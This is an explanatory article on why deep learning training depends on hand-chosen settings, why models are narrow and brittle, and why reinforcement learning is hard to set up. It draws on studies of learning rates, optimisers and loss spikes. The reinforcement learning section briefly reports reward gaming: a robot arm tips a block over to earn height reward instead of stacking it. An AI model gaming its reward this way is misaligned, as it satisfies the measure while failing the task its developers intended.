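# Deep learning's narrowness, brittleness and need for expert tuning, and how long these limits may last

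## What does it mean to call deep learning narrow and brittle?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that recognises dogs or translates sentences, engineers take a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers until the function's outputs match the examples. Deep learning became the best-known technique in artificial intelligence soon after 2012, and today's chatbots are built with it.

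Critics have made three complaints for much of that time. Specialists have to choose many training settings by hand, and a poor choice can spoil the result. A system does only the task its builders trained it for. And a system that works well can fail badly after a change that a person would hardly notice. People loosely call all of this "narrow" and "brittle". The psychologist Gary Marcus's much-discussed list of objections in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) mixes these complaints with several others. Telling the complaints apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

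### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron holds a number, its activation. Each connection between neurons carries another number, its weight, which sets how much one neuron's activation counts towards the next. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, illustrate this with a toy network that sorts pictures of animals. Suppose one layer has neurons for paws, a head of hair and two legs, with activations of 0.17, 0.76 and 0.98, and that their connections to a "human" neuron have weights of 0.2, 10.0 and 12.7. Multiplying and adding gives

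0.17 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 10.0 + 0.98 × 12.7 = 20.08.

After the threshold of 9 is subtracted, the "human" neuron outputs 11.08. The "dog" neuron has weights of 18.0, 0.05 and 0.05 and a threshold of 5. Its sum is about 3.15, so subtracting the threshold gives a negative result, which a common rule sets to zero. The network therefore answers "human". (The printed sums in the notes mix up some of the weights, so their totals differ slightly.) In a real network, nobody labels a neuron "paws". Training produces its own patterns, which people may or may not recognise afterwards as features. Training also adjusts the thresholds, usually called biases, in the same way as the weights. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

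Adjusting the weights requires a score for how wrong the outputs are. That score is the loss, and a common version of it is the average squared gap between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

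The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times the input. Suppose the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, so the correct *w* is 3, and training starts from *w* = 1. The output is 2, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16, and the slope of the loss is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves *w* to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. With a learning rate of 0.001, the loss falls only to 15.7. With 0.3, *w* overshoots to 5.8 and the loss rises to 31.4, then to 61.5 on the next step. Only the learning rate differs between the three runs. Large networks follow the same general pattern. According to *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), a small learning rate may make training slow, and one that is too large can make it oscillate or diverge.

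The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people fix before or outside training, whereas training adjusts the weights. There are many others. Batch size is the number of examples used for each estimate of the gradient, since using the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Network size is the number of layers and their width, roughly the number of neurons in each. The initial weights, usually random, also matter. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues found in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) that random starting values in two parts of their game-playing system could make it predict large rewards before it had learned anything, which delayed learning. Starting the output weights of those parts at zero eased the problem.

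In 2025, for example, Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 5,120. The learning rate peaked at 0.0007, the weight decay was 0.05, and most batches held 8,192 stretches of text, each 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Values that work well for one model may not suit another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a learning rate of 0.0006 for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.0001 for one with 13 billion, while the batch grew from half a million tokens to two million. Tuning means trying several such values and keeping the best. Donner and colleagues' notes for beginners do not cover practical training, which they call "as much of an art as it is a science".

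Developers train large models in stages. In pretraining, they run the process above on a huge, varied dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, making actions that earn reward more likely. In-context learning does not change the weights. Instead, the user includes instructions or a few worked examples in the input, and the model uses them to do the task. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples.

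### Training sensitivity, narrowness and brittleness in use

Training sensitivity is how much the result of training changes when the hyperparameters or the random seed change. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run is an example. The team reused a recipe that had worked well on a model a quarter of the size, with a rescaled learning rate, but the loss kept spiking. The engineers lowered the cap on the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2, then capped the weight updates as well, then began skipping suspicious updates altogether. At 80,000 steps the loss was still spiking. They rebuilt the internal records of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, but this helped for only a few thousand steps. A different optimiser worked for a little longer before it also failed.

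Adding a component to the network that keeps certain internal quantities at a steady scale finally worked. The loss rose briefly, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not spike again. The original design may not have been at fault, however. Llama 3's developers seem to have trained much larger models without the extra component, and Marin's engineers think better hyperparameters might have been enough.

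A deep learning system is narrow if it is competent only at the task, or kind of task, that developers trained it for. Language systems around 2020 were a clear example. Engineers started from a broadly pretrained model, but Brown and colleagues noted that strong performance on a particular task typically still required fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. A person, by contrast, can tell you whether a sentence describes something happy or sad as soon as you ask. A narrow system may be excellent at its one task, but the next task requires a new dataset and another round of training.

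A trained system is brittle in use if its performance drops sharply after a change that a person would handle easily. Marcus describes an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about a passage of text. In one case, they added a sentence about an invented quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl" to a passage about the quarterback John Elway and Super Bowl XXXIII. Additions of this kind cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%, though the questions and their answers had not changed. Researchers call a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on "distribution shift". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that irrelevant information in a maths problem could still significantly reduce the accuracy of newer systems.

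The line between narrowness and brittleness is a matter of judgement, because it depends on when a changed task counts as a new one. The terms are also used inconsistently. Hafner and colleagues use "brittleness" for the effort of retuning a reinforcement learning algorithm when it moves from video games to robots, which is training sensitivity. Both words were applied to AI before deep learning succeeded. Marcus notes that the Lighthill report of 1973, which helped bring on a collapse in AI research, described the field as "too brittle, too narrow and too superficial" for practical use. He adds that symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules, were often brittle too.

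### Why one complaint does not settle the others

DeepMind's 2015 Atari system matched or beat human experts on a large sample of video games with a single set of hyperparameters. Somebody had to find those settings, but nobody had to repeat the search for each game. The system was still narrow, because it learned every game separately and carried nothing over from one to the next. A later DeepMind method, A3C, was also brittle. It failed at the brick-breaking game Breakout when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the game slightly, by altering the height of the paddle or putting a wall in the middle of the screen.

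Marin's model was difficult to train, but it turned out to be broadly capable. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that it beat Olmo 2 32B, previously the best fully open-source model of its type, on 32 of 42 tasks.

The model was also brittle at one point. A late version scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the questions came in one standard format, though its score in another format was reasonable. The engineers had fixed the loss spikes by changing the network, but they traced this gap to the training data, which accidentally included test questions in the second format. This left the model much worse at handling the notation of the standard one. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the last stage of training with cleaner maths data and better shuffling, and the score in the standard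 format rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. Benchmarks are a limited test of reliability, and the finished model still scored below Olmo 2 on GSM8K. Even so, its difficult training did not leave it narrow or prone to failing when a question changed format.

### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus, then at New York University, published his paper on 2 January 2018. He described deep learning as a statistical technique that works well when data are plentiful and new cases closely resemble the training examples. His ten concerns went well beyond tuning, narrowness and brittleness. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reported that deep learning researchers took 72 hours to start a Twitter debate over the paper.

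| Marcus's concern about deep learning | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| It needs very large amounts of data | Narrowness, in part, since a new task needs its own examples |
| It has limited capacity for transfer | Narrowness and brittleness in use |
| It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses within clauses | Outside the three |
| It struggles with open-ended inference | Outside the three |
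| It is not transparent enough | Outside the three |
| It does not combine well with prior knowledge | Outside the three |
| It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Outside the three |
| It presumes a largely stable world | Brittleness in use |
| It approximates well, but its answers are not fully trustworthy | Brittleness in use |
| It is difficult to engineer with | Mostly brittleness in use, with a little on training sensitivity |

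Marcus hardly discusses training sensitivity. In the section on engineering, he mentions work by Henderson and colleagues on how hard deep reinforcement learning results are to replicate, and remarks that automating the development of such systems has a long way to go. The paper's support for the claim that deep learning needs too much tuning is limited to this couple of sentences.

Marcus thought that many of his concerns came from one problem, a failure to generalise beyond the space of the training examples. His simplest evidence was a set of experiments from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, then tested them on the rest. They copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network would return 14, or 1110. Every training example had ended in 0, so nothing in training had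 pushed the last output towards 1. Adding neurons or layers did not help. The examples fit the rule "copy the number but end in 0" just as well as "copy the number", so the networks' answers were consistent with their training. Marcus's point was that people readily settle on the simpler rule and the networks did not.

He proposed a milder remedy than the paper's reputation might suggest. "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning," he wrote, and he suggested using it as one tool among many. He wanted to combine it with symbolic systems, which handle abstract rules well, and to borrow more from the psychology of how children learn. He also asked for systems that set their own goals, as children do, and for harder tests, such as games that require players to apply skills learned in one to another.

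The circumstances behind the complaints have changed much since then. Developers now build one general-purpose model that people use for many tasks, often with no further training. A small number of specialists do the tuning for all those users. Hundreds of people are typically listed on a large model's release, though on most days a single person kept Marin's run going.

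## Why does training depend so much on settings chosen by hand?

The one-weight network in the previous section learned well with a learning rate of 0.1 and failed with 0.3. A few lines of algebra show that its limit is exactly 0.25. Large networks have similar limits, but nobody can calculate them in advance, and they change during training.

### The learning-rate limit

Near its lowest point, a smooth loss has the shape of a bowl. For a single weight *w* whose best value is *b*, the bowl is

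loss = (a/2) × (w − b)².

The number *a* is the curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes as *w* moves. The slope at *w* is a × (w − b), and gradient descent subtracts the learning rate, written η, times that slope. The error, meaning the distance w − b, therefore changes by the same factor at every step:

new error = (1 − ηa) × old error.

The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η has to be below 2/a. Between 1/a and 2/a, each step carries the weight past the bottom of the bowl but still brings it closer, while above 2/a each step takes it further away. The earlier network had a curvature of 8, which gives the limit of 0.25. With η at 0.3, each step multiplied the error by −1.4.

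With one weight, an engineer who knew the curvature could set η to 1/a and reach the bottom in a single step. With two weights, no single learning rate can do this if the curvature differs between directions. Suppose the loss is a long, narrow valley, with a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along it. The learning rate must be below 0.02 for the error across the valley to shrink. At 0.019, that error shrinks a hundredfold in 44 steps, but the error along the valley takes about 240 steps to shrink as much. At 0.021, the error across the valley grows by a factor of 1.1 each step. After 50 steps it is 117 times its original size, and the part of the loss due to it, which depends on its square, is almost 14,000 times larger.

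A cautious engineer could choose 0.002, but the shallow direction would then need about 2,300 steps. The best single value, 2/101 or roughly 0.0198, needs about 230 steps but is only 1% below the value at which training fails.

### What changes in a real network

Real networks have millions or billions of directions, and the curvature changes as the weights move. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this change in curvature using a loss with only two weights, (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, following earlier work by Lewkowycz and colleagues. The loss is zero wherever the weights multiply to 1, so the minima form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is small where the two weights are about equal and large where one is much bigger.

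If training starts at w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.3 with a learning rate of 0.15, the curvature is about 16, which is too steep for that rate, so the steps overshoot by growing amounts. The loss climbs from 0.02 to about 2.5 in nine steps. But the overshooting pulls w₁ down to about 3.1, where the curvature is below 10 and the same learning rate is safe. By step 14, the loss is lower than at the start. On a graph, this would look much like the loss spikes in large training runs, though the paper lists the cause of those spikes as an open problem.

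A deep network is sensitive to the size of its random starting weights, which is set before training begins. A neuron with *n* inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have a typical size *s*, the sum is typically about s√n times the size of the inputs, so signals keep their size from layer to layer only if *s* is close to 1/√n. If the scale is 10% too large, 64 layers, the depth of Marin's model, multiply the signal by about 446. If it is 10% too small, they shrink the signal to about 1/850 of its original size. Gradients pass back through the same layers and are scaled in the same way. This arithmetic applies to a plain stack of layers, and modern networks also have shortcuts around each layer that reduce the effect.

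Normalisation layers control the size of a network's activations during training. The usual kind, RMSNorm, divides a layer's activations by their root mean square, which brings their typical size back to 1. A single activation can still reach √d in a layer of width *d*, or about 90 for a width of 8,192. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes splitting the activations into groups and normalising each group separately, which lowers that maximum. This added another setting, the number of groups, and the engineers used two for the model with 3.7 billion parameters and four for the models with 7 and 32 billion.

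Warmup starts the learning rate near zero and raises it over the first few thousand steps, when the loss surface tends to change quickly. The K2 models began at one ten-thousandth of their peak rate. Someone has to choose how long warmup lasts, and the K2 engineers chose 3,000 steps for most models and 4,500 for the largest.

AdamW, long the standard optimiser for language models, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient *g*, and another, *v*, of the gradient's square:

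m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new w = w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here λ is the weight decay and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the narrow valley, gradients in the steep direction are about 100 times larger for the same error, but AdamW divides them by a √v that is also about 100 times larger, so the weights move at similar speeds in both directions. This works only if the steep and shallow directions line up with individual weights. Two newer optimisers, Muon and SOAP, avoid this limitation by rescaling the updates to whole matrices of weights.

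In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tuned eight settings for the optimizer AdamW: learning rate, weight decay, warmup length, β₁, β₂, ε, the cap on the gradient and the batch size. Common practice does not always show which value to use. For ε, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, gives 10⁻²⁰, while Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA used 10⁻⁸ in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. The NVIDIA team named the lack of systematic tuning of ε as a limitation.

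AdamW's averages also lag behind changes in the gradients. When engineers raise the batch size mid-run, they usually raise the learning rate too, but *v* still reflects the old gradients for a while. The steps can then exceed the stability limit until *v* catches up. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, attributes the spikes at its batch-size changes to this delay.

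### Why tuning one setting at a time can mislead

Batch size and learning rate are a simple example of how settings interact. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size B. Each step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η, so the variance of the step is proportional to η²/B. Khona and colleagues explain that, to keep this variance constant, the learning rate should change in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

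The best learning rate depends on the batch size, the weight decay and the size of the model. Suppose an engineer gets a good result with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.004, then tries batches of 64 without changing the learning rate. The steps become twice as noisy and the loss gets worse. The engineer concludes that small batches do not suit the model, but a fair test would have used a learning rate of 0.002.

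The K2 engineers took account of this when they chose a batch size for their largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. They compared two batch sizes on small networks of three widths, and tried nine learning rates for each combination, or 54 runs in all. Halving the batch reduced the final training loss by between 2.7% and 5.1%. On held-out text, the loss fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% at two widths and rose by 0.1% at the third. This was thin evidence for halving the large model's batch, which they did, but repeating the comparison at full size would have taken many times as much computation as the run itself.

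Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, going through the whole list repeatedly until no single change lowered the loss by more than a small threshold. For a model with 130 million parameters, doubling the warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263. This procedure can still miss a better result that requires changing two settings at once.

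The choice of optimiser for one small component can also affect how stable training is. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) compares three ways of dividing such a model between two optimisers, Muon and AdamW. When AdamW trained the router and Muon trained the main body, the loss spiked two, six and two times in runs with three random seeds. The other two arrangements produced no spikes.

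### The border between success and failure

For the bowl-shaped loss, the border between learning rates that work and learning rates that fail is a single point, 2/a. In real networks it can be far more complicated. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a tiny network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, using a separate learning rate for each of its two layers. He drew maps in which each pixel showed whether a complete training run converged or diverged. He zoomed in on the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time, and new detail kept appearing over more than ten powers of ten. He found the same in all six of his set-ups, including one with small random batches and one with a single training example.

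Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the exercise on a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. This small one, with 95,973 parameters, learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare's works. Torkamandi trained it with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for everything else. The stable region had a chaotic border, whose fractal dimension ranged from about 1.54 to 1.98 depending on where it was measured. A smooth line has a dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. These maps may overstate the chaos a little, because a run counted as converged only if its loss had fallen below a threshold and steadied by the end. Part of the border may therefore separate good runs from slow ones.

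Even a simple loss can produce such a border. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a cosine ripple to the loss x² and ran gradient descent with many learning rates between 0 and 1.5. The border became fractal once the ripple was strong enough that the loss no longer curved upward everywhere, which happens when the ripple's amplitude divided by the square of its wavelength exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. On a rippled surface, a tiny change in the learning rate moves the next step to a point with a different slope, so runs with nearly equal learning rates follow different paths.

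An engineer choosing settings rarely encounters this detail, which lies along the border. Some stretches of the border are not fractal, and Sohl-Dickstein picked the regions to magnify by hand. He notes that the best settings are typically near the edge of instability, as in the valley example, but engineers usually leave a margin. When researchers tuned the mixture-of-experts model, for instance, spikes appeared only at twice the learning rate they selected. A factor of two is a narrow margin when nobody knows where the edge is, but it is much larger than structure in the fifth or tenth decimal place.

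### What tuning is worth

Studies of optimisers give the clearest measurements of how much tuning matters, because a new optimiser can look good just by comparison with a badly tuned old one. Several papers claimed that their optimisers trained language models about twice as fast as AdamW. According to a study by Wen and colleagues that first appeared in 2025, many of these papers took AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, including a learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate can make AdamW up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues' best AdamW settings for a model of similar size included a learning rate of 0.008, about thirteen times as high.

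Researchers compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured each optimiser's speedup by working out how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same final loss. They tuned every optimiser separately on the smaller models, then used formulas fitted to those results to set the most sensitive hyperparameters at 1.2 billion. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast and scored no better on standard tests. Small tuning errors often changed the ranking. For instance, doubling SOAP's learning rate eliminated its lead over Mars, another optimiser.

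Careful tuning did not settle every dispute. A separate benchmark by Semenov and colleagues from around the same time ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attributed this mostly to the much smaller batches in that benchmark, and partly to differences in tuning.

They forecast that, among larger models, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But when Khona and colleagues later trained a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with twice the batch size. Muon averaged 63.5 on coding tests against AdamW's 59.0, though AdamW was ahead in maths, by 84.0 to 80.8. The researchers carried learning rates over from one optimiser to the other by matching the size of the updates, rather than tuning each optimiser separately.

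*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, a method that keeps more of the advantage. It holds the overall size of each main weight matrix constant, so training changes only the matrix's direction and those matrices no longer need weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball also finished with a lower loss than AdamW, but the researchers chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand for this largest comparison.

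*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, October 2026) compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, trying 23 candidate settings for each on every task. The models were tiny, two for language and one for images, with at most 34 million parameters. The researchers trained the image model on two versions of its dataset and ran the best settings with five random seeds. When both optimisers saw the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, Muon still won on images but AdamW won on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of its training time in this implementation.

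They also measured how much the tuning mattered by comparing the average validation loss over the run with that of the best of the 23 candidates.

| Candidates tried, chosen at random | AdamW: average shortfall | Muon: average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

A handful of trials recovered most of the benefit for both. But people had already narrowed the candidates to plausible ranges, so the table leaves out much of what an expert contributes. Five trials also take little compute for a model of this size, while the developer of a very large model may be able to do only one full training run.

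### Loss spikes in large runs

Earlier models also had repeated loss spikes like Marin's. Google's developers saw about 20 while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Each time, according to *COPUS*, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that seemed to have triggered it. Meta's engineers logged similar instabilities while training OPT-175B, also from 2022, and lowered the learning rate before restarting.

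In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested the idea behind skipping data, that one bad batch causes the spike, on small models they had deliberately made unstable with high learning rates. Skipping the batch and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spike. Giving the normalisation layers adjustable scaling factors worked much better, which suggests that the network's design and current state matter more than any particular batch.

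The same researchers traced a slower kind of failure to AdamW and rounding. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. AdamW's separate step sizes make the average score drift during a long run. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but developers use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. One common 16-bit format can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512, so scores that drift to 300 and 301 can become identical.

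Chen and colleagues checked this by changing only the precision of the final layer in a 28-million-parameter model. The run failed early with the lowest precision and later with mixed precision, but stayed stable with 32-bit numbers, even though the scores still grew. In larger tests, two runs that differed only in learning rate looked almost the same for most of training before one deteriorated and did not recover. The conditions were extreme, with high learning rates and no weight decay, and adding weight decay would have delayed the failure. Still, the results show that a healthy loss curve does not guarantee that the settings will work for the whole run.

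A training method that works on a smaller model may fail on a larger one. Khona and colleagues found that the standard version of SOAP, which relies on slightly outdated gradient statistics, oscillated but eventually settled down on a model with 621 million parameters, and diverged on one with 8 billion.

Recent reports describe very different experiences of training large models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges" that rollbacks relieved only temporarily. Its developers found two remedies that worked, which were to limit extreme values inside the experts and to let the router briefly use an older copy of the weights after a spike. They say they do not fully understand why these worked.

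*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports no loss spikes in the final training run of a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. The router was unstable in the first attempts, and the team redesigned the rule that spreads work evenly among the experts, which introduced new settings. The model also had several other components meant to improve stability, so it is hard to know which of them made the final run stable.

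Some spikes do no lasting damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on models trained on text and biological data, describes several that subsided within a few steps without intervention. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had essentially the same loss on held-out data.

*K2-Horizon* gives the fullest count of loss spikes. Its engineers recorded a spike whenever the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. This test is sensitive, so its counts are not comparable with Trinity's count of zero. The table includes spikes from stretches of training that the engineers later discarded.

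| K2 model (parameters) | Training steps | Spikes | Rollbacks | Longest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 67 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 226 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 509 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 105 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 33 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion | 450,000 | 376 | 40 | 4,217 |

Size alone does not explain the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model spiked far more often than the 32-billion one, although both were trained on the same batches in the same order and both used the grouped normalisation. The engineers suspect that spikes continued late into training because they kept the learning rate at its peak. Only the smallest model had a falling learning rate, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. But that model also differed in other ways, including its vocabulary and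 training length.

The rollbacks could be expensive. The longest one on the 7-billion model undid training on about 440 billion tokens, or 2% of the total.

A program monitored the largest model's loss and restarted the run after a serious spike, but it could get stuck in a loop. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run restarted from step 199,500 and usually spiked again near the same step, until the engineers went back to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later, the run restarted from a single checkpoint more than forty times and recovered only after another rollback to an earlier checkpoint. The team could have programmed the monitor to avoid such loops but chose not to. Repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who decides how far back to go.

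## Why is reinforcement learning especially hard to set up?

In pretraining, engineers give the network a fixed dataset with a right answer for every example. Reinforcement learning has neither, because the system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Since the system learns from the results of those actions, the policy also determines its training data. Training can fail in several ways, including when the learning rate is too high.

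### Why early mistakes last

Suppose there are two buttons, and only the green one gives a reward of 1. The policy has one adjustable number, which sets the probability *p* of pressing green. In ordinary supervised training, each example includes the correct answer, and training with the usual loss raises this number by 1 − p per step, times the learning rate. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the average increase is p × (1 − p), times the learning rate, because the system learns only when it happens to press green. If p is 0.5, the increase is half as large as in supervised training. If p is 0.01, so that the system is confidently wrong, the increase is a hundred times smaller (0.0099 against 0.99), and reinforcement learning corrects the mistake much more slowly.

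In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay from his time at Google Brain, Irpan (2018) describes a simulated two-legged robot that learned to move along on its back. He guesses that it first fell forward through random movements, which earned more reward than standing still. It then probably learned to do a backflip because that earned slightly more. Once the robot was always landing on its back, wriggling forward from there would have been easier than learning to get up and run.

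Designers counter this with exploration, for example by adding random noise to the actions or a bonus for keeping the policy varied. The amount of noise or bonus is one more setting to choose. With too little exploration, the policy gets stuck repeating its early behavior, and with too much, most of the data are useless. The right amount also depends on the task. Henderson, Islam and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) that, of four algorithms tested, DDPG did best on a stable running robot but poorly on a one-legged hopper, which random nudges easily knock over. On the hopper, it learned only to stay upright until time ran out.

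### Estimates built on estimates

Many algorithms also estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward that will follow from it. A game can last thousands of steps, so the algorithm does not wait for the real total. It trains each estimate towards a target that contains another estimate:

target = reward now + γ × estimated value of the next situation.

The discount factor γ is a hyperparameter slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an overestimate of 10 in one situation adds 9.9 to the target for the situation before it.

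A textbook example shows how badly this can go. Situation A always leads to B, B leads to the end of the game, and there is no reward anywhere, so both true values are zero. A crude network with one weight *w* estimates A's value as w and B's as 2w. When training uses the step from A to B, the target for A is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is further from zero than the current estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such update makes w 9.8% larger, and after 50 updates it is about 107 times its starting size. A lower learning rate slows the growth but cannot stop it. Each update from B cuts w by 40%, so the estimates are safe if the data contain enough visits to B, but how often B appears depends on the policy, or the older versions of it, that produced the data.

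### Rare and misleading rewards

If only one sequence of 20 presses on two buttons wins a game, random play finds it about once in a million attempts. Until then, every reward is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. Designers can add rewards for partial progress, but they have to choose the size of each one, and these rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. Irpan describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the policy learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without stacking the block.

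### Runs that differ only in their seed

Henderson and colleagues trained the two-legged robot ten times with identical settings but a different random seed each time, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. Irpan concludes, a little more cautiously, that careful selection of runs can produce such a gap. Even so, five runs was a lot at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

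The settings made even larger differences. PPO, a popular algorithm, scored 2,790 on the hopper with a policy network of two 64-neuron layers, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 neurons. By one common measure, each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much, so that network probably needed a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on updates. The researchers also ran three published implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, with the same hyperparameters, and the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the two-legged robot.

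Irpan's own example was balancing a pendulum, one of the simplest tasks available. After he had fixed all his bugs, seven of ten runs worked and three failed, though only the random seed differed. He had expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks, and it took six. If supervised code did no better than chance 30% of the time, he wrote, he would be sure it had a bug. When reinforcement learning code failed, he could not tell whether the cause was a bug, bad hyperparameters or bad luck.

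Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of the problems Irpan described, which was too optimistic about variation between runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran the algorithms PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, the same share as in Irpan's ten runs, though the set-ups differed and the match may be a coincidence.

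The usual way of reporting results can hide such failures. On that pendulum task, the range within one standard deviation of the average did not include the cluster of failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer to measure the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the task's range of scores. This gap never exceeded 5% in their supervised experiments and was often far larger in reinforcement learning. Adding normalisation layers narrowed it for PPO but made little difference to SAC. The advice to beginners has not changed much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long practical guide, warns that a "single lucky seed is not evidence".

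### What 160,000 training runs show about tuning

Those studies mostly kept the settings fixed or changed them one at a time. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) searched a much wider range of settings. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The tasks included simulated robots, mazes and Atari games.

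The study covers only offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded actions and rewards, and imitation learning, in which it copies demonstrations. In both, the data are fixed and the system does not explore during training. The results show that training is still very sensitive under these conditions, but not how sensitive it is when a system gathers its own data.

For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried 200 combinations of settings, using random search and TPE, which concentrates on promising values. Tuning changed the rankings. With their inventors' recommended settings, the algorithm BCQ beat another, IQL, across 49 datasets, but IQL came out ahead after tuning. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, was near the bottom of some earlier leaderboards. After tuning, it ranked around the middle on the control tasks, and a version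 that copies only the better recordings came first on Atari.

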